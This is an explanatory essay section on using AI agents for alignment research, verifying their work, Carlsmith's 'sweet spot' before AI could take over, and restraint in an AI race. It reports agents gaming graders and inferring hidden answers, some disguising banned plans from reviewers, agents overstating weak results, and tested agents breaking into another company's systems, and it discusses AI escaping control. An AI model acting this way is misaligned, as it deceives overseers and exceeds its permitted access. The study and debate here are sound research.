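### AI agents doing alignment research in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote the essay, the idea of AI agents doing alignment research was mostly a proposal. Researchers have since tried it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

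gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

For example, a method recovers 0.75 of the gap if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the strong model could reach 80% when trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

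A separate server graded the work against answers the agents couldn't see, but the agents still found ways to game the grading, such as exploiting accidental patterns in the data or using the scores to work out some of the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed some, the agents found others. The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

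*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used stricter grading. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once without damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers then tested the leading methods on a benchmark they had kept hidden, on larger models, and in conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior.

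The best methods closed from 26% of the gap to a perfect score, for flattery, to 96%, for gaming the test. The improvements carried over to the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. This comparison favors the agents, because each human had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

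Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, agents reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, though some agents tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so the figure could leave out cheating that the model doesn't recognize.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what the safety loop requires, with one AI helping to align a stronger one. But the score came from the same kind of automated audit whose results Sonnet 5 was working to improve, and it covered only the ten failures.

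Both studies are direct evidence about alignment research, and they support Carlsmith's optimism about work with a clear score. They don't show that people can verify research without one, because humans had already chosen the failures and decided how to measure them.

### When experts grade the work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to normal science. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent and asked original authors to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further money for experiments. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, so it bears directly on alignment. The other was about detecting when data has changed in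 a way that makes a model unreliable, which is relevant to alignment only by analogy.

The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tended to drop their ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, then present the negative results as findings. AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carried on with the same approach. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways.

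This is more encouraging for verification than the scores suggest, because the expert graders could tell that the research was bad, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. But the graders had spent months answering the same questions, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A developer using AI to answer a new safety question wouldn't have graders who had already spent months on it. Since both papers were poor, the study also couldn't test whether the AI reviewers would recognize a good one.

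Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test on capabilities research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that they had never seen. That technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. The agents overstated these results in their write-ups.

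Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had a number to compare with the prose. By analogy, exaggeration could be harder to spot in conceptual alignment research, where the write-up may be most of the evidence a reviewer has.

### What a proof can verify

Formal proofs avoid the problem of persuasive prose because a simple program can check every step, no matter who wrote the proof. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI-written mathematical proofs that were compelling but false. If the AI had been required to write them as formal proofs, a program would have rejected them.

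Carlsmith wants AI to formally verify software, which would benefit from such checks, and he expects people to find AI's cybersecurity work easier to evaluate than its alignment research. Proofs help less with alignment because a proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. A programmer can state precisely what it means for a program never to read outside its own memory, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for an AI not to seek power against human interests, and writing one would itself be conceptual research.

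None of the experiments above involved grading conceptual alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that would come closer, in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. It resembles Carlsmith's idea of planting flaws in philosophical arguments. In both, the organizers know where the errors are, so they can measure how many the reviewers miss and which methods help. A developer would still have to judge whether reviewers who find planted errors would also find unintentional ones.

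## Does AI become useful for safety before it becomes too dangerous?

Even if people could verify an AI's safety research, they would still have to run the AI that produces it. An AI that understands alignment as well as the best human experts may also be able to work out how to escape its developer's control. If AI becomes that dangerous before it becomes useful for safety, the safety loop never starts.

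### The case for alignment first

In *The Compendium*, a 2024 collection of arguments about extinction risk from AI, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues object to the plan of using each AI to help align the next. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they write that this plan "has an ordering error", because people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. They complain that the plan assumes the problem will be solved along the way, but nobody explains how, except to say that the unaligned AI systems will help.

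This goes further than Yudkowsky's argument that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. If Leahy and colleagues are right, such an AI couldn't do much good through many small contributions either.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a proposal from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes a trade-off. Early AI systems with human-level abilities may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them adds to the risk they are supposed to remove. The early systems would also have to be either aligned or controllable enough to do useful work while misaligned, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely. They call the plan to use AI to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes",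 though they concede that it might work if companies had a detailed version of it and were far more cautious than they are now.

Anyone who accepts this objection needs another source of alignment research. The obvious source is human researchers, but MIRI's leaders doubt they are clever enough. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They want people to enhance human intelligence first, for example through whole brain emulation, and have the smarter humans work on alignment.

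Somebody would have to stop AI development in the meantime. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. Inspectors would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and governments would restrict research into better algorithms. The halt could last for decades.

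Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last long enough for the enhanced humans to finish their research. In a March 2026 essay on capability restraint, he estimates that biological enhancement would take more than a decade. He wrote the essay while working at Anthropic, but says he speaks only for himself. Scientists would have to develop the methods and produce the enhanced people, who would then do their research at the speed of a biological brain. Emulations could work much faster, but he thinks they are a long way off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on them directly. Even with a lot of help from AI, he expects emulations to take longer to develop than a capable automated alignment researcher.

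### The sweet spot

Carlsmith answers the ordering objection by arguing that AI may become very useful some time before it can take over. He calls the range in between the "sweet spot". In this range, AI is capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get it to do the work, but has no realistic option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place.

The upper limit depends on the world as well as the AI. People can raise it with better countermeasures, such as stronger cybersecurity, and AI can help build them. The lower limit may vary with the task. For example, AI might be able to help countries negotiate before it can do good alignment research.

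The strategy that Carlsmith builds on this idea has five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create one with better countermeasures.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Learn to get the AI's best work on safety.
4. Do a great deal of that work.
5. Hope that the situation is then much better.

AI for AI safety can fail in three main ways. There may be no sweet spot, because AI can already take over by the time it is useful enough for safety work. AI development may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for it to matter. Or people may have enough time but be unable to get good safety work out of the AI.

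Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes very useful for safety at a capability level of 20 and could take over at 26.

rounds in the sweet spot = (takeover level − useful level) / frontier gain per round

If the frontier gains 3 per round, people have two rounds. If AI speeds up capabilities research and the gain rises to 6, they have one. Countermeasures that raise the takeover level to 32 would restore the second round, but spending a round learning to elicit good work would leave them with one again. If the takeover level is 20 or lower, they have no time at all, because there is no sweet spot for restraint to prolong.

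Nobody has shown in general which level comes first. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that an AI may not need to know much about its own situation to do research on topics such as interpretability. He also considers the worry that alignment research is an unusually dangerous job to give an AI because it involves human psychology, game theory and computer security. He agrees that this favors using AI for narrower science, such as brain emulation. But frontier models already learn about all three subjects from the internet text they train on, and he thinks the extra risk is worth taking.

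The 2026 experiments in which Claude agents improved alignment methods are some evidence for a sweet spot, because the agents did useful research while far less capable than a takeover would require. But the results of this research could be clearly scored, and it is hard to say whether it amounts to the radical improvement that Carlsmith's definition requires. If AI becomes good at conceptual research only at a much higher level of capability, the ordering objection could still hold for the work that is hardest to check. Developers also cannot take their countermeasures for granted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

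### When safety depends on the AI's motivations

Carlsmith expects that limits on what an AI can do won't contain a superintelligence, so developers who want to build one will eventually have to leave the sweet spot. They then enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to.

The danger in this zone is a matter of degree. An AI with one difficult route to power might hold back because it mildly dislikes the methods involved, or because it isn't ambitious enough to take the chance. If it has many easy routes, its scruples have to rule out every one of them, and even a weak desire for power may be enough to tempt it. The danger also depends on whether a single AI could take over alone or thousands would have to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk too often assume the most extreme case.

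Mistakes about an AI's motivations become much more serious past the sweet spot, because developers may not get another attempt. Within the sweet spot, a misaligned AI that fools its developers may ruin their research, but they are still in charge and can try again.

At this point Carlsmith largely agrees with Leahy and colleagues that alignment has to come before anyone builds such a system. They disagree about who can do the alignment work beforehand, and Carlsmith thinks AI systems in the sweet spot can do much of it. His fifth step is vague, but it can be made somewhat more specific: by the time developers leave the sweet spot, they need good reason to trust the next AI's motivations. They also have to keep making progress on motivations as frontier AI advances.

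### How people could waste the opportunity

AI may automate capabilities research well before it can do the safety work people need, partly because capabilities research is easier to evaluate. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train an AI on and few experts to grade its attempts. Even if AI becomes good at both kinds of research at once, developers may have too little time left for safety work or spend too little on it.

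Carlsmith considers these risks extremely serious and says he has no clever reply to them. Developers have to provide the computing power, staff and money, and somebody has to create the time. He adds that rushing alignment research while AI capabilities are exploding would be extremely dangerous, even with AI doing most of the work.

The capabilities loop may already have begun. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. But writing code is only part of capabilities research, and Epoch AI's experiment with training methods showed that AI was still far from doing all of that research alone.

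Safety work can speed up capabilities. Carlsmith replies that people can focus on using AI labor well when it arrives, without trying to make it arrive sooner. He also thinks it is often worth speeding up the applications that matter most for safety, especially when they overlap little with general capabilities. He argues that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers will probably add little by comparison.

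This last argument is weaker for automated researchers than for most safety work. An agent that can design and run training experiments to make a model more honest can probably also run experiments to make it more capable. If a safety team builds the first good agent of this kind, the team's contribution to capabilities might not be small.

Critics also worry that companies will use "AI for AI safety" as cover for racing ahead. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, but he wants to judge the strategy separately from misuse of the slogan. If the strategy is sound, he says, its supporters should say so and find other ways to limit the misuse. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because he doesn't say what those other ways are. Outsiders would need some way to tell a company that is carrying out the strategy from one that only talks about it, such as how much of its computing power goes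 to safety. Carlsmith also shares the related worry that people will become complacent, and says developers need a detailed account of how they will hand work over to AI.

### Holding back in a race

Restraint would give people more time, but a country that holds back may simply lose to a rival that doesn't. Many people compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In the March 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues that the situation may be more hopeful than that. He gives an example with two countries that could each build superintelligence. These are the risks of extinction as one of the countries might see them, assuming that it gets there first if it races:

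| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country races | 50% | 50% |
| Country holds back | 60% | 10% |

If the rival is racing, the country can cut the risk from 60% to 50% by racing too, perhaps because it trusts its own safety work more. If the rival is patient, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Neither country needs to be altruistic to hold back, because racing would endanger its own people. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the other to give up.

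A country that isn't sure what its rival will do has to weigh both columns. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the extinction risk from holding back is 60% × (1 − p) + 10% × p, which is below 50% when p is above 20%. So a country that cared only about avoiding extinction should hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

Most governments also care who ends up in charge. Suppose the country assigns a value of 1 to a future it leads, 0.75 to a shared future, 0.5 to a future led by its rival, and 0 to extinction. Racing is then worth 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if the rival is patient and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it races, so the country should hold back only if p is above about 63%. This threshold rises if the country places less value on a future led by its rival.

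This is why Carlsmith warns against assuming that the other side will defect. If both governments assume this, both will race, and each will take the other's behavior as proof that it was right. But he admits that the example may not fit. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever its rival does, and won't want an agreement either.

Even if governments agreed to pause AI development, they would struggle to maintain the pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI could also speed it up. Carlsmith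 guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident that a pause would hold for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, but he is much more doubtful that it could last for decades.

He also thinks the early years of a pause would be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest alignment progress first. But during a pause, people would keep dying of other causes and civilization would stay exposed to other catastrophes. Using rough figures for both, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, assuming the pause works perfectly and has no side effects. In practice, he worries that enforcing a pause could concentrate power in dangerous ways or give up a democratic lead to authoritarian countries. He still supports serious work on restraint, but disagrees with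 people who want to abandon technical alignment research and focus entirely on a ban.

### Should people save restraint for the sweet spot?

If people can only manage a limited amount of restraint, the sweet spot looks like the best time to use it, because an earlier pause would have to rely on less useful AI and a later one would leave people working with systems that could already take over. Carlsmith finds this argument attractive but not decisive, since early restraint might make later restraint easier by getting governments to build the institutions and practice cooperating. He also says people are right to be skeptical of anyone who promises to race ahead and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous.

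*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives more reason for skepticism. Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks which developments would stop governments from restraining AI later, even if they wanted to. He counts an AI as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do enormous harm directly or substantially help to build a system that could. Carlsmith expects AI in the sweet spot to be capable of driving rapid capabilities progress, so by Barnett's definition, the systems that Carlsmith wants to pause with are probably already too dangerous to have trained.

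Training an AI takes far more hardware than running it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, and governments can find and monitor that many. Once trained, the model can run on a few chips, so governments would have to watch a much larger number of small sites. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve this. The files for the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies, so no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all. Limits on what human researchers may study would also achieve much less if the model can do AI research.

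Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is and that people may recognize it only after passing it, and therefore recommends acting early. The same uncertainty is a problem for Carlsmith's second step, since people can't deliberately stay in the sweet spot if they can't tell when they have entered it or are about to leave.

The two positions are partly compatible. For now, Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report their AI's capabilities, and diplomacy. None of these measures stops AI development, and Carlsmith also wants governments to have working ways to slow or stop it before they need them. The positions conflict over when to pause, because a pause that begins before anyone trains AI able to automate AI research can't make use of such AI. Barnett shows that waiting makes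 restraint harder, but he doesn't weigh this against the value of the safety work the AI could do. Which matters more depends mostly on how long it would take to solve alignment without AI's help. Barnett's timing is safer if humans could do it during a pause of a few years, but if they would need decades, an early pause would probably break down before they finished.

### Restraint by a single company

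A company can also hold back without waiting for governments to agree. Carlsmith describes two ways to do this. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means spending its extra time on safety while its rivals catch up. Or it can drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use.

A leading company could let its safety researchers use each new model for a month before its capabilities researchers get it. This would delay the capabilities loop without delaying the safety loop. It would also use up a little of the company's lead with each model, so the company could continue only while it was still ahead. A month is short for most research, and the rule wouldn't bind other companies.

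A government can bind every company in its country, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about international agreements. He thinks it would be reasonable to bar companies by law from going ahead until a neutral third party has certified that they meet clear safety standards. But rival countries would struggle to find a third party they both trust. Inspectors might need to see how an American model works to judge whether it is safe, and the United States would expect Chinese inspectors to pass what they learned to their government.
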